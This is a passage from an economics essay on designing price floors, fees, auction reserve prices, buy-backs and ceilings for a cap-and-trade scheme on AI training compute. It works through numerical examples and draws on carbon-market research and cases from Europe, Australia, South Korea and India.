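|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2m | $2m | 120 | $240m |
| $1m | $1m | $2m | 120 | $240m |
| $2m | $0 | $2m | 120 | $240m |
| $3m | $0 | $3m | 110 | $330m |
| $5m | $0 | $5m | 90 | $450m |

Wood and Jotzo's result is therefore correct for fees up to $2m and wrong above that. A page earlier, they write that a fixed fee "always" makes the effective price higher than trading alone would. That is wrong in a closed scheme for fees up to $2m, though it can be right for a small country that buys allowances on a large international market. Their diagrams do include a price floor that takes emissions below the cap when reductions are cheap, so they knew this could happen.

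In the model from Heindl, Wood and Jotzo's *Combining International Cap-and-Trade with National Carbon Taxes* (2014), a tax produces extra reductions only when it has made allowances worthless and taxed firms alone have cut more than the cap requires. Fankhauser and colleagues also mention this exception but consider such a high tax unlikely. Their own figures suggest that it isn't so unlikely. They imply a European carbon price of about €15 a ton in November 2010, and France had planned a carbon tax of €17 for that year. If every firm under the European cap had faced the French rate, the tax would have been enough to make allowances worthless.

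This exception is the normal case for a price floor. A $5m floor is unnecessary when allowances sell for $8m. The authority wants it for years when they sell for $2m, and in such a year a $5m fee is well above the level at which computation starts to fall.

The authority can still choose the wrong fee. If it sees allowances trading at $2m and charges a $3m fee to reach the $5m floor, the allowance price will drop to zero and one more unit will cost only $3m. The fee has to be $5m to reach the floor. A variable fee set to the difference between the market price and the floor would also end up at $5m, because the authority would have to keep raising it as the allowance price fell.

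Other costs that rise with computation have the same effect as a fee. Fankhauser and colleagues point out that when one trading scheme raises electricity prices, the increase works like a tax on firms that need allowances under another scheme. If higher electricity prices added $1m to the cost of every 10^25 FLOP, the allowance price in the low-demand year would fall to $1m and developers would still use 120 units. A subsidy of $1m for every unit that a developer refrains from using would have the same effect, but the treasury would pay for it.

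### A legal minimum on private trades

Suppose the authority leaves all 120 allowances in circulation but forbids anyone to sell one for less than $5m. In a year of low demand, two developers each value their *q*th unit at 14 − 0.2*q* million dollars, so their combined demand matches the running example. The authority has given the first developer 90 free allowances and the second 30.

Without the rule, the first developer sells 30 allowances to the second at $2m each. Both then use 60, and the last unit is worth $2m to each. With the rule, the second developer buys only 15 allowances, because its 45th unit is worth $5m and its 46th is worth less. The first developer has 75 left. It uses 70 and leaves five unused, because a 71st unit would be worth nothing to it.

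Total use falls only from 120 to 115, but the compute is now badly divided. The first developer runs computations worth almost nothing while the second goes without computations worth nearly $5m. The rule reduces the total value of their computing from $960m, when each used 60, to $917.5m. That loss of $42.5m is $8.5m for each unit of computation cut, compared with $3.5m under the auction reserve price.

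The rule nevertheless leaves the first developer $25m better off. It receives $75m for 15 allowances instead of $60m for 30, and it has ten more units of compute, which are worth $10m to it. The second developer is $67.5m worse off.

With a different free allocation, the rule might not reduce computation at all. If the first developer received 70 allowances and the second 50, the second would value one more at slightly under $4m and would refuse to pay $5m. The two would not trade, and each would use all the allowances it received. Total computation would stay at 120, but $20m of value would be lost. If the authority instead auctioned all 120 allowances at $2m each, each developer would buy 60 and neither would need to trade.

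Developers would have a strong reason to evade a price floor. The seller could charge the official $5m for an allowance and give the buyer a $3m discount on something else, such as rented chips. An authority that missed the discount would record a price of $5m when the buyer had effectively paid $2m.

South Korea set a temporary minimum price in its carbon market in 2021. According to ICAP's *Korea sets temporary floor price for ETS* (2021), the environment ministry banned exchange trades below 12,900 won (about $11.57) for up to a month from 19 April. It set the minimum 10% below the lowest price of the previous five trading days, so at first the minimum was below the market price and blocked no trades. Analysts expected a surplus of 24 million allowances at the end of June.

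Carbon Pulse's *SK Market* (2021) reported on 6 May that prices had risen 28% from their April low. On 17 June, Carbon Pulse reported that they had fallen to their lowest level since February 2016 in an oversupplied market. The minimum price may have encouraged buyers for a few weeks, but it didn't remove the surplus.

India's market in renewable energy certificates had a lasting legal minimum price and a large unsold stock. The Central Electricity Regulatory Commission's *Determination of Forbearance and Floor Price for the REC framework* (2017) reports about 18.5 million certificates awaiting sale. Between April and December 2016, only 1% to 3% of the stock sold each month.

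The commission mainly blamed weak enforcement of the rule that requires electricity distributors and others to buy renewable power or certificates. Certificate sales rose from about 450,000 in December to nearly 1.6 million in January while the minimum price stayed the same, which supports this explanation. But the commission also warned that an unreasonable price would put buyers off and make the stock grow further, and it cut the minimum. These certificates resemble safety credits more than allowances, because producers can keep creating them.

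### When computation falls

Let *K* be the cap, *v*(*K*) the value of the last unit when developers use the whole cap, and *D*(*f*) the number of units they want when one more costs *f*. If the authority enforces a floor of *f* through a full auction or a fee, and developers trade freely, they use

*Q* = min(*K*, *D*(*f*)).

One more unit costs them the larger of *v*(*K*) and *f*, so the floor reduces computation if *f* is greater than *v*(*K*) and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

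In the running example, a $5m floor therefore reduces average use over the two kinds of year from 120 units to 105, whether the authority uses a reserve price or a fee.

The formula doesn't apply to a legal minimum price for private trades, because that rule neither withdraws allowances nor charges for computation. Such a minimum reduces compute use only if it leaves allowances with a holder that has no need for them.

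Market prices don't reliably show whether a floor has worked. In the examples above, computation fell to 90 under both the reserve price and the fee, but allowances cost $5m under the reserve price and nothing under the fee. Allowances also cost $5m under the legal minimum, where computation was 115. To measure a floor's effect, an authority has to count the allowances that developers surrender and compare that number with an estimate of what they would have surrendered without the floor.

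### What can change while computation stays the same

A fee too small to reduce computation can still raise money, depending on how developers got their allowances. If the authority auctions all of them and developers know about the fee in advance, the fee raises no extra revenue. In the low-demand year, a fee of $1m per unit brings in $120m, but auction revenue falls by the same amount. Total revenue stays the same because neither the total cost of a unit nor the number of units has changed.

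If developers learn of the fee only after the auction, the authority collects $120m in fees on top of the $240m they have already paid for allowances. Fankhauser and colleagues warn that repeated changes of this kind damage a regulator's credibility, and developers who expected another surprise would bid less at the next auction.

When the authority gives allowances away, the fee in effect taxes them and moves money from developers to the treasury. The right to use 120 units is worth $240m in the low-demand year because such rights are scarce, and this value goes to whoever receives the free allowances. A fee of $1m per allowance halves that value and sends the other $120m to the treasury. The developer with 90 free allowances loses $90m and the developer with 30 loses $30m, although each still uses 60 units.

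In the high-demand year, a $5m fee would transfer $600m of the $960m scarcity value, again without reducing computation. A $5m reserve price would transfer nothing, because the market price is already above it. Both kinds of floor lead to the same amount of computation under a full auction, but developers with free allowances have good reason to prefer the reserve price.

Some authorities may want to take back this windfall. Wood and Jotzo note that the economists Grafton and Devlin saw this advantage in a rental charge on permits in 1996. Fankhauser and colleagues object that governments often present such a tax as an additional cut in emissions when its main effect is to shift who pays. They say the government must also withdraw allowances for the tax to reduce emissions. In the running example, the authority could combine the $1m fee with a cut in the cap from 120 to 110. An allowance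 would still cost $2m, so one more unit would cost $3m with the fee.

The division of compute between developers can also change. Free trade gives every developer the same value for its last unit, as Heindl and colleagues explain, unless transaction costs or market power prevent this. A fee that everyone pays does not change the division. Suppose instead that only one of the two equal developers has to pay the $1m fee, perhaps because the other has labelled its research as inference. The allowance price falls by $0.5m, to $1.5m. The developer that pays the fee cuts its use from 60 units to 57.5, and the other increases its use to 62.5.

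The total is still 120, and the worse division of compute costs the two developers only $1.25m between them. For a safety scheme, it matters more which developer is more dangerous. If the developer that avoided the fee has the weaker safeguards, the fee has moved compute to the riskier developer. If the authority charges the fee only to developers with weak safeguards, compute moves to those with stronger ones, and the scheme may reduce risk without reducing total compute.

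## Choosing how to enforce the floor

In a year of low demand, developers want only 90 of the 120 allowances at the $5m floor. To hold the floor, the authority can buy back the other 30, refuse to sell them below an auction reserve price, or charge an extra fee on computation high enough that they go unused. Wood and Jotzo compare these three methods. Each can bring computation down to 90 units, but they put the cost on different people and fail in different circumstances.

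### Buying allowances back

The authority promises to pay $5m for any allowance a holder offers before the surrender date, and it cancels the ones it buys. No holder will then sell to anyone else for less. Suppose the authority has given away all 120 allowances. Developers keep 90 for uses worth at least $5m each and sell the other 30 to the authority for $150m. Using those 30 would have been worth only $105m to them, so they gain $45m at taxpayers' expense.

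A buy-back with no spending limit is a hard floor, because the market price can't fall below $5m while the authority keeps buying. A spending limit makes the floor soft. If the authority has only $60m, it can buy 12 allowances at $5m each, and the remaining 108 will trade at $3.2m. If it paid the market price instead, it could buy 16 allowances at $3.6m each, but the price would still be below the floor.

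The authority can't know in advance how much it will have to spend. In a very weak year, the *Q*th use might be worth only 10 − 0.1*Q* million dollars. Developers would then want 50 allowances at $5m each, and the authority would have to buy the other 70 for $350m. If nobody wanted to compute at that price, it would have to spend $600m. Wood and Jotzo warn that this kind of contingent liability, a debt that falls due only if prices are low, could make its promise to buy hard to believe.

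Free allocation causes most of this problem. If the authority auctions all 120 allowances and guarantees to buy them back at $5m, bidders will pay at least $5m for each. In the low-demand year, the authority takes in $600m, pays out $150m and keeps $450m, the same as it would earn with a reserve price. However, it must keep enough of the revenue to fund the buybacks, and Wood and Jotzo note that governments often earmark auction revenue for other purposes.

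A buy-back costs the authority more if developers can trade with a scheme that has no floor. Suppose foreign allowances sell for $2m and developers may use them at home. A developer can sell a domestic allowance to the authority for $5m, replace it with a foreign one and keep the $3m difference, without computing any less. If the foreign market is large enough for its price to stay at $2m, developers will do this with all 120 allowances. The authority then spends $600m instead of $150m, and domestic computation stays at 120 units. Any reduction happens abroad, and only if the foreign scheme has a fixed cap. If the authority also offered to buy foreign allowances, there would be no limit on what it could owe. According to Wood and Jotzo, a buy-back is compatible with international trade only if every linked scheme has the same floor, which exchange-rate movements would make hard to maintain.

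### Withholding allowances at auction

A reserve price needs no such budget, because the authority withholds allowances instead of buying them. But it is a soft floor, since the market price can still fall below the auction minimum, as Fischer, Reins and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Legal and Economic Case for an Auction Reserve Price*.

The authority can withhold only allowances it hasn't already given away. In the earlier case of 100 free allowances and 20 for auction, withholding all 20 raised the low-demand price only to $4m, the value of the 100th use. Reaching $5m would require removing ten more, which developers already own.

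The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *K* again be the cap and *G* the number of allowances given away. When the authority withholds everything else, the price is *v*(*G*), the value of the last use that the free allowances permit. The floor *f* holds if *v*(*G*) is at least *f*, which is the same as saying that *G* is no larger than *D*(*f*), the number developers want at the floor price. The authority therefore has to keep for auction at least

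*K* − *D*(*f*)

allowances, which is the surplus at the floor price. In the low-demand year that is 120 − 90 = 30, or a quarter of the total.

| Given away | Offered at auction | Sold at $5m, low demand | Allowance price | Units used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 90 | $5m | 90 |
| 60 | 60 | 30 | $5m | 90 |
| 90 | 30 | 0 | $5m | 90 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | $4m | 100 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | $2m | 120 |

The share of allowances the authority must auction depends on how weak a year it wants to prepare for. In the very weak year described above, the surplus is 70 allowances, so the authority would have to auction 58% of its 120 allowances. The European Union planned to auction 57% of its carbon allowances from 2021 to 2030. With that share, a compute authority would give away about 52 allowances, and the price in the very weak year would fall to about $4.8m, just below the floor.

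Fischer and colleagues describe how a consignment auction can keep free allocation without losing control of supply. Recipients must put their free allowances up for sale and receive a share of the proceeds, as in auctions used by the American sulphur dioxide market and California. Suppose the authority auctions all 120 allowances, including 100 that belong to developers, at a reserve price of $5m each. In the low-demand year, 90 sell for $450m, and developers receive five-sixths of this, or $375m, for their 100. The floor holds, but a developer that was given ten allowances receives $37.5m for them and has to pay $50m to buy ten back. Fischer and colleagues accept that firms facing foreign competition may consider this too little compensation.

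Jotzo and Hatfield-Dodds (2011), in *Price Floors in Emissions Trading to Reduce Policy Related Investment Risks*, note that the market price can dip below the reserve after an auction. How far it falls can depend on when developers learn that demand is low. Suppose the authority sells 30 allowances each quarter and everyone expects high demand. If developers learn after the third auction that demand is low, the authority can withhold the last 30 and the price falls only to $5m. If they learn after the fourth, all 120 are in circulation and the price falls to $2m. Carbon prices in California fell below the auction reserve in 2016, according to Fischer and colleagues.

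The authority also has to fix the reserve price independently of the market. The EU already uses a secret minimum price to cancel carbon auctions when bids are well below the market price. This protects against a badly attended auction, but the minimum falls when the market price falls. If compute allowances were trading at $2m, such a minimum would also be close to $2m.

Cheap imports undermine a reserve price more completely than free allocation does. If developers can use foreign allowances that cost $2m, none of them will bid $5m at home. In the low-demand year, they would buy 120 abroad for $240m, and the authority would sell nothing. Jotzo and Hatfield-Dodds considered several remedies for Australia. One was to require more than one foreign unit for each ton of emissions, but such a ratio is hard to match to a moving price. In the compute example, requiring 2.5 foreign allowances per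 unit would cost developers $5m per unit when each allowance sells for $2m, but $10m if that price doubled. Another was for a government agency to buy all the foreign units and resell them at the domestic price, but the agency would lose money if prices moved against it. Jotzo and Hatfield-Dodds preferred to keep the reserve price for domestic permits and add a fee on imported ones.

### Charging the difference

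A variable top-up fee equals the floor minus the allowance price, or zero if the allowance price is already above the floor:

*t* = max(0, *f* − *p*).

When demand is high, allowances cost $8m and the variable fee is zero. A fixed fee would still charge developers $5m per unit that year, and avoiding that charge is the main advantage of letting the fee vary.

When demand is low, the formula gives a fee of $3m on top of a $2m allowance. In a closed scheme, that combination can't last, because 30 allowances are spare when the total cost per allowance is $5m. As with a fixed fee, the allowance price falls to zero, and the variable fee rises by the same amount, to $5m.

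The fee puts a floor under the total cost of computing but makes the value of allowances more volatile. Allowances that would have been worth $8m in one kind of year and $2m in the other are now worth $8m or nothing. A developer that received free allowances and counted on selling the spare ones bears this loss, whereas a buy-back or a successful reserve price would raise the value of its allowances from $2m to $5m.

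### Which allowance price to subtract

Allowance prices change daily, so the rules have to specify which price the authority subtracts from the floor. Wood and Jotzo list three candidates: the market price on the day a firm surrenders its allowances, the price the firm paid for them, and the average price over the compliance period, usually a year. The most detailed advice on the subject comes from a 2011 Australian law whose floor never took effect. The law created a carbon market with a floor of 15 Australian dollars from July 2015, to be enforced by a reserve price at domestic auctions and a "surrender charge" on foreign credits cheaper than the floor. The Business Council of Australia's *Submission to the Department of Climate Change and Energy Efficiency* (2012) objected that both the floor and the charge would distort the market. The EU later required Australia to drop the floor before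 linking the two markets, and Australia then abandoned carbon pricing.

While the government was still designing the charge, it asked researchers at the London School of Economics for advice. Hepburn, Chapman and colleagues (2012), in *The 'surrender charge' on international units in the Australian ETS*, show why the price a firm paid for a credit is a poor basis for the charge. A firm that bought a foreign credit for $10 would owe a $5 charge. If the price then rises to $14, the firm can sell its credit, buy another for $14 and owe only $1. If the price instead falls to $1, the firm can keep its old credit and still owe $5, although a new buyer would owe $14. After the fall, a firm with more $10 credits than it needs could emit another ton at a real cost of only $6, which is the $5 charge plus the $1 it could have got by selling the credit.

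The rule also encourages side deals. A developer could pay $1m for a compute allowance, show an invoice for $5m and owe nothing instead of $4m. Even an honest buyer has little reason to bargain, since it will pay $5m in total even if the seller charges less. Free allowances are also a problem because their purchase price is zero. In a high-demand year, a developer would owe $5m on each free allowance unless it first sold the allowance and bought another for $8m.

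Using the market price on the surrender date removes these opportunities, but Wood and Jotzo warn that firms with market power could push the price up just before they pay. This would be especially easy in a closed compute scheme, because allowances are worth nothing when the floor is binding and few people have a reason to trade. Two developers could sell one allowance back and forth at $5m and lose nothing overall. If the authority took $5m as the market price, the fee would be zero, and developers could go back to using all 120 allowances.

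An annual average is harder to manipulate because developers would have to keep up the false price for longer, but it can be badly out of date. Suppose allowances trade at $4m for half a year, until developers realise that demand is low and the price drops to zero. The average is $2m and the fee is $3m, so one more unit costs only $3m and developers use 110 units instead of 90. The fee can also be too high. If allowances are worthless for half the year and demand then turns out to be high, they would settle at $6m, for an average of $3m, and developers would also pay a $2m fee. Computation would stay at 120 units, but holders of free allowances would lose $2m per unit to the fee in a year when no top-up was necessary.

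As a compromise, Hepburn and colleagues recommend using the average market price over the month before surrender. They would calculate it from public trades in existing credits, because contracts for future credits sell at a discount that reflects the risk that the seller won't deliver. Firms would still bear some risk. With a $15 floor, a firm that buys at $16 and sees the price drop to $10 would owe another $5, for a total of $21. Hepburn and colleagues considered exempting anyone who had paid more than the floor price, but that would protect a purchase at $15.01 and not one at $14.99. They concluded that insuring traders was not the government's job, since firms could buy shortly before surrendering or hedge the risk.

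Jotzo and Hatfield-Dodds would instead base the fee on an international benchmark price, announce the fee in advance and keep it fixed for a period such as six months. Firms would know what they owed, but the fee could be too high or too low until the next period. Suppose the floor is $15 and foreign credits cost $10, so the fee is $5. If foreign credits then fall to $6, an imported credit costs $11, which is below the floor, until the government updates the fee.

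Someone also has to supply the official price. Australia's Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water has proposed choosing a source of spot prices for carbon credits each year, with data from market intermediaries. It would publish the companies' names but not the data. A compute market might have only a handful of developers trading with one another, so even a month of trades could be easy to distort. The compute authority could instead take the price from its own auctions, but auctions large enough to give a reliable price may also be large enough for a reserve price to work without any fee.

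### Wood and Jotzo's case for a fee

Wood and Jotzo prefer the fee mainly because of the public budget and international trade. The fee never requires the government to buy allowances, and it works even if the government has given them all away. They point out that a variable fee brings in money during a recession, when the government may want to spend more. They expect the extra administrative cost to be small, since the authority already measures and checks emissions for the trading scheme.

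The fee also works with imports because it applies to domestic use rather than to the allowance. If foreign allowances cost $2m, a $3m fee brings the cost of a unit to $5m. The allowance price doesn't fall to zero because a larger market sets it. At that cost, domestic developers use 90 units, but total computation may not fall because developers abroad may use the 30 spare allowances.

This argument is less persuasive for a closed compute scheme, which has no imports. In such a scheme, a fee acts as a floor only once it has made allowances worthless, a case that Wood and Jotzo's formula leaves out. Jotzo had partly moved away from the pure fee by 2011, when he and Hatfield-Dodds recommended a reserve price for domestic permits, arguing that it is simple and doesn't interfere with trading.

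### The European case for a reserve price

When Fischer and colleagues wrote, European carbon prices had mostly stayed below €10 a ton for a decade, although the European Commission had projected €30. They argue that a low price shows emission cuts are cheaper than legislators expected, so a sensible legislator would want more of them. A reserve price makes this adjustment automatically, and it suits a market that already auctions most of its allowances. They expect a well-chosen reserve to bind rarely, and think one that keeps leaving allowances unsold should prompt a review of the whole scheme.

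The Commission objected that a price target would change the nature of a market based on quantities. Europex, which represents energy exchanges, also argues that a floor would undermine the way the market forms prices. Fischer and colleagues reply that the cap is a political decision, so the market price has always depended on politics.

A more serious obstacle was the suspicion that a reserve price might legally count as a tax. Most EU environmental laws need the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states, meaning 55% of them representing 65% of the population. But "provisions primarily of a fiscal nature" need the agreement of every member state. The Commission tried to introduce a carbon and energy tax in the 1990s, failed to get unanimity, and then turned to emissions trading, which could pass by majority. According to Fischer and colleagues, Commission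 economists feared that a reserve price would make unanimity necessary again, but nobody had commissioned a formal legal analysis.

Fischer and colleagues conclude that unanimity is unnecessary. A tax is a compulsory payment for which the payer gets nothing specific in return. A bidder at an auction gets an allowance that it can use or sell, and bidding is optional because firms can also buy allowances from each other. They also cite an aviation case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the trading scheme was not a tax, fee or charge. The court's adviser had reasoned that supply and demand determine the price of an allowance. That reasoning is weakest when a reserve price is binding, because the authority has then set the auction price.

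Even a fiscal measure needs unanimity only if it is "primarily" fiscal. Fischer and colleagues say that a reserve price is meant to strengthen the incentive to cut emissions and that its effect on revenue is uncertain. The second point is true but not very strong. In the running example, the $5m floor nearly doubles revenue, and only a reserve price above $12m would bring in less than the $240m the authority would earn without one. Some legal scholars also read the unanimity rule more broadly. Georg Freytag argues that the rule exists to protect national budgets, so a measure's effect on budgets should determine whether it needs unanimity, regardless of whether it is a tax or a fee. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the exact meaning of "primarily" fiscal remains uncertain.

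Member states could also object under a separate rule that requires unanimity for measures that significantly affect their choice of energy sources. Poland, which got 83% of its electricity from coal and lignite, used this rule to challenge the market stability reserve, a mechanism that withholds carbon allowances when too many are in circulation. The court rejected the challenge in 2018 because it reads exceptions to majority voting narrowly. Fischer and colleagues expect a reserve price to survive such a challenge for the same reason, but none of the judgments they cite concerns a reserve price. The court also observed that the mechanism "does not intervene directly to set the price of allowances", and an opponent could argue that a reserve price does.

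A top-up fee would be harder to defend under the same definition of a tax, since developers must pay it and receive nothing they can sell. A compute authority without the power to tax may therefore be able to set a reserve price but not charge a fee. The definition of a tax varies between legal systems, so the authority would have to check which one applies before it gives allowances away. After a large free allocation, a buy-back could be its only lawful way to enforce the floor.

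### Matching the mechanism to the scheme

Bellona's *Benefits of a Long Term Floor Price for UKETS* (2022) observes that governments typically use a reserve price when the floor covers a whole trading scheme and a top-up tax when it covers only part of one. For a closed compute scheme that auctions most of its allowances, the reserve price is better because it needs neither a buying fund nor an official market price. The top-up fee becomes more attractive as free allocation or imports increase. The table compares the three mechanisms in a low-demand year with a $5m floor.

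| | Buy-back | Auction reserve price | Variable fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action by the authority | Buys 30 allowances | Withholds 30 allowances | Charges $5m per unit |
| Public budget if all 120 are auctioned | Gains $450m | Gains $450m | Gains $450m |
| Public budget if all 120 are free | Loses $150m | No revenue, and the floor fails | Gains $450m |
| Allowance price when the floor holds | $5m | $5m | $0 |
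| Kind of floor | Hard if spending is unlimited | Soft | Applies to total cost, not to the allowance price |
| Effect of foreign allowances at $2m | Bill rises to as much as $600m | Developers stop bidding at home | Fee falls to $3m and the floor still holds |
| Typical failure | The money runs out | Too few allowances are left to withhold | Developers manipulate the reference price |
| Choose it if | Most allowances are free, the authority cannot levy a fee, and imports are banned | The authority auctions more than the largest surplus it expects | Most allowances are free or imports are allowed, and the authority can levy a fee |

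## Setting the cap, the floor and the ceiling together

The $5m floor costs $105m in a low-demand year. Whether it prevents enough harm to justify that cost depends on how fast the harm from one more unit rises with the total number of units. The same information determines the best cap and whether the authority should have a price ceiling, a price at which it issues extra allowances when demand is high.

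### A price or a cap when demand is uncertain

Suppose the authority estimates that the 120th unit of compute does $5m of harm. Averaged over the two kinds of year, that unit is also worth $5m to developers, because 17 − 0.1 × 120 = 5. If the authority must act before it knows demand, it could therefore set a cap of 120 units or charge $5m per unit with no cap. Under the charge, developers would use 150 units when demand is high and 90 when it is low.

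Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the standard comparison of the two policies. A regulator with perfect information can reach the same result with either, but under uncertainty each usually misses the best outcome. Weitzman asks which comes closer.

Let *b* be the amount by which marginal harm, the harm from one more unit, rises with each unit used. If *b* is $0.02m, marginal harm rises only from $4.4m at 90 units to $5.6m at 150. If *b* is $0.15m, it rises from $0.5m to $9.5m over the same range.

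In the low-demand year, the charge removes 30 units worth $105m to developers. With the flatter harm curve, those units would have done an average of $4.7m of harm each, or $141m in total, so the charge does better than the cap by $36m. With the steeper curve, they would have done only $82.5m of harm, so the charge does worse by $22.5m. In the high-demand year, the charge allows 30 extra units worth $195m to developers. These do $159m of harm with the flatter curve and $217.5m with the steeper one, so the charge again does better by $36m in the first case and worse by $22.5m in the second.

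The general formula takes only a few lines. Let *c* be the amount by which the value of compute falls with each unit, which is 0.1 in the example. Let *θ* be the amount by which a year's demand raises or lowers the value of every unit. Here *θ* is 3 or −3, so its average is zero and its variance *σ*² is 9. If developers use *x* units more than 120, the extra units are worth (5 + *θ*)*x* − *cx*²/2 and do 5*x* + *bx*²/2 of harm. The net gain compared with the cap is

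*θx* − (*b* + *c*)*x*²/2.

With a charge of $5m, developers expand until the last unit is worth $5m again, which happens at *x* = *θ*/*c*. Substituting this into the net gain gives *θ*²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²). The average over all years is therefore

*σ*²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²).

With *c* = 0.1 and *σ*² = 9, the formula gives $36m for *b* = 0.02 and −$22.5m for *b* = 0.15. Weitzman derives the formula for a good such as clean air, using the cost of producing the good instead of the value of compute. A price does better than a cap if *c* is greater than *b*, and worse if it is smaller. More uncertainty about demand makes the choice more important but doesn't change which policy is better. Uncertainty about the level of harm doesn't affect the result, provided it is unrelated to demand.

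Weitzman also noticed that the risks are lopsided. If marginal harm rises very steeply, or if the marginal value of compute is nearly flat so that a small error in the price causes a large change in use, the loss from choosing a price has no limit. A price can have an equally large advantage only if both curves are nearly flat and the harm curve is flatter. Weitzman therefore expected that planners who do not know the slopes would often choose quantities to avoid very bad mistakes.

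### Demand and danger may rise together

The formula assumes that both curves are straight and that a change in demand shifts the value of every unit by the same amount. The later paper *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty* tests the comparison with curves estimated from data and errors that multiply costs instead of adding to them.

For AI, the assumption that demand and harm are unrelated is probably more doubtful. Developers may want more compute because a new kind of model can do more valuable work, and that model may also be more dangerous. In a footnote, Weitzman shows that such a correlation strengthens the case for a quantity limit. In the compute example, the advantage of a price falls by the covariance of demand and marginal harm divided by *c*. Suppose marginal harm is $2m higher than expected when demand is high and $2m lower when demand is low. The covariance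 is 3 × 2 = 6, and dividing by 0.1 gives $60m. With the flatter harm curve, the $36m advantage of a price then becomes a $24m disadvantage. A swing of only $1.2m in each direction would cancel the $36m advantage.

The correlation could also have the opposite sign. If developers that are short of money cut their safety work first, a unit of compute may do more harm in a weak year than in a strong one. The authority would then have a stronger reason to set a floor.

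Weitzman's quantity policy sets a separate quantity for each producer, so a price has the further advantage of moving production to whoever can do it most cheaply. Tradable allowances do this too, so his single-producer formula fits a compute market where every unit is equally harmful. If some units are more harmful than others, trading can be worse than fixed limits. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that this is possible even when the exchange rate between two regulated goods reflects their expected marginal benefits. This supports felipecalerof's objection that a FLOP at one company is not interchangeable with a FLOP at another.

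### Combining a floor and a ceiling with the cap

Weitzman compared a single price with a single quantity because both are simple and common, and conceded that he had no deeper reason for considering only those two. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, combined them. Wood and Jotzo describe the scheme as having tradable licences, a price floor and a price ceiling, and paying firms a subsidy for every licence they don't need. The subsidy works like a promise to buy back allowances at the floor price. Roberts and Spence found that the combination has significantly higher expected net benefits than a price or a quantity limit alone.

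To find the best floor and ceiling for the compute example, start with the best level of use in each kind of year. It is the level at which the last unit is worth exactly as much as the harm it does:

5 + *θ* − *cx* = 5 + *bx*, so *x* = *θ*/(*b* + *c*).

The value of the last unit is then

*p* = 5 + *bθ*/(*b* + *c*).

With *b* = 0.02, the best outcome is 145 units at $5.5m in the high-demand year and 95 units at $4.5m in the low-demand year. The authority can achieve both by issuing 120 allowances, setting a floor of $4.5m and selling extra allowances at $5.5m. With *b* = 0.15, the best outcome is 132 units at $6.8m in the high-demand year and 108 units at $3.2m in the low-demand year.

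The table shows the average gain per year compared with a cap of 120 and no floor or ceiling.

| Policy | Flatter harm curve (*b* = 0.02) | Steeper harm curve (*b* = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of $5m, no cap | $36m | −$22.5m |
| Cap and $5m floor | $18m | −$11.25m |
| Cap and best floor ($4.5m or $3.2m) | $18.75m | $9m |
| Cap, best floor and best ceiling | $37.5m | $18m |

If the authority knows the curves, a cap with a price floor and ceiling can't do worse than a charge or a cap alone, because both are special cases of it. It becomes a charge when the floor and ceiling are set at the same price, and a plain cap when the floor is zero and the ceiling is too high for the price to reach.

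As the harm curve gets steeper, the best floor falls and the best ceiling rises. If marginal harm is constant, both are $5m. With an extremely steep curve, they approach $2m and $8m, which are the prices the market would reach under the cap alone.

The $5m trial floor is therefore exactly right only if every unit does the same harm. With the flatter curve it is slightly too high, but this costs only $0.75m a year on average. With the steeper curve, a $5m floor is worse than no floor, although any floor between $2m and $4.4m would still be an improvement. The $5m floor stops being useful when *b* reaches 0.1, the slope of the value curve.

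A floor also changes the best cap. With the flatter harm curve, an authority that has a $4.5m floor but no ceiling should issue 145 allowances instead of 120. Developers use all 145 when demand is high, and the floor holds them to 95 when demand is low, so the result is the same as with a floor, a ceiling and a cap of 120. This could allow a political bargain in which developers accept a floor in return for a looser cap. The bargain is risky if the floor is soft, because with 145 allowances in circulation and no working floor, developers would use 140 units in a low-demand year.

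Two settings are enough here only because there are two kinds of year. Suppose there is also a medium year, in which the *Q*th unit is worth 17 − 0.1*Q* million dollars. The best use in that year is 120 units, but a cap of 145 with a $4.5m floor would allow 125. The authority needs the cap, the floor and the ceiling to achieve the best use in all three years. With more kinds of year it would need more steps, and in the limit it would offer each allowance at a price equal to the harm from that unit.

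Theorists have proposed many elaborate schedules of this kind, but regulators rarely use them, as Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010) observe in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*. In their simpler version, the best schedule is steeper when the overall cost of cutting pollution is more uncertain, and flatter when firms differ more in ways the regulator can observe.

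Later simulations have mostly concerned climate policy. Wood and Jotzo report that Pizer, Burtraw and colleagues, and Fell and Morgenstern reached the same conclusion as Roberts and Spence. They also report Philibert's finding, from modelling, that floors and ceilings could give similar climate results at a lower expected cost. In practice, *The economics of the EU ETS market stability reserve* reports that prices in California, Quebec and RGGI rose again after auctions in which the floor had been binding, so the floor had not permanently replaced the market price in any of the three.

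These results don't transfer automatically to AI. Carbon dioxide accumulates over many decades, so one year's emissions add little to the total, and the harm from one more ton hardly changes within the year. Compute has grown much faster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If yearly use quadruples every year, the latest year accounts for about three quarters of all compute ever used. A single year can therefore matter a great deal, even if the danger depends on the accumulated total.

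### Limiting the extra allowances

A ceiling is safe only if the authority has a good idea of how high demand could go. Suppose the harm curve is the steeper one and the ceiling is $6.8m, but a breakthrough raises the value of the *Q*th unit to 30 − 0.1*Q* million dollars. Developers would want 232 units at the ceiling price, so the authority would have to issue 112 extra allowances. The last unit would do $21.8m of harm, more than three times what the developer paid for it. Society would be $112m worse off than if the authority had kept the cap at 120.

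An allowance reserve avoids this problem. As Wood and Jotzo explain, it resembles a price ceiling, but the total number of allowances stays limited. If the authority offers only 12 extra allowances at $6.8m each, developers can never use more than 132 units. In the breakthrough year they use all 132, and the price rises to $16.8m. This is still below the best total of 172, but it is $138m better than the plain cap.

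If the authority believes anything above 120 units is unsafe, it should take the reserve from within the cap. It could issue 108 allowances at first and release the other 12 only if the price reaches $6.8m. In a high-demand year it would release them all, and the price would settle at $8m. In a low-demand year it would keep them, and the price would be $3.2m. This reserve gives developers some relief from high prices and acts as a floor, because the authority never sells the last 12 allowances for less than $6.8m.

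### The shape of AI harm

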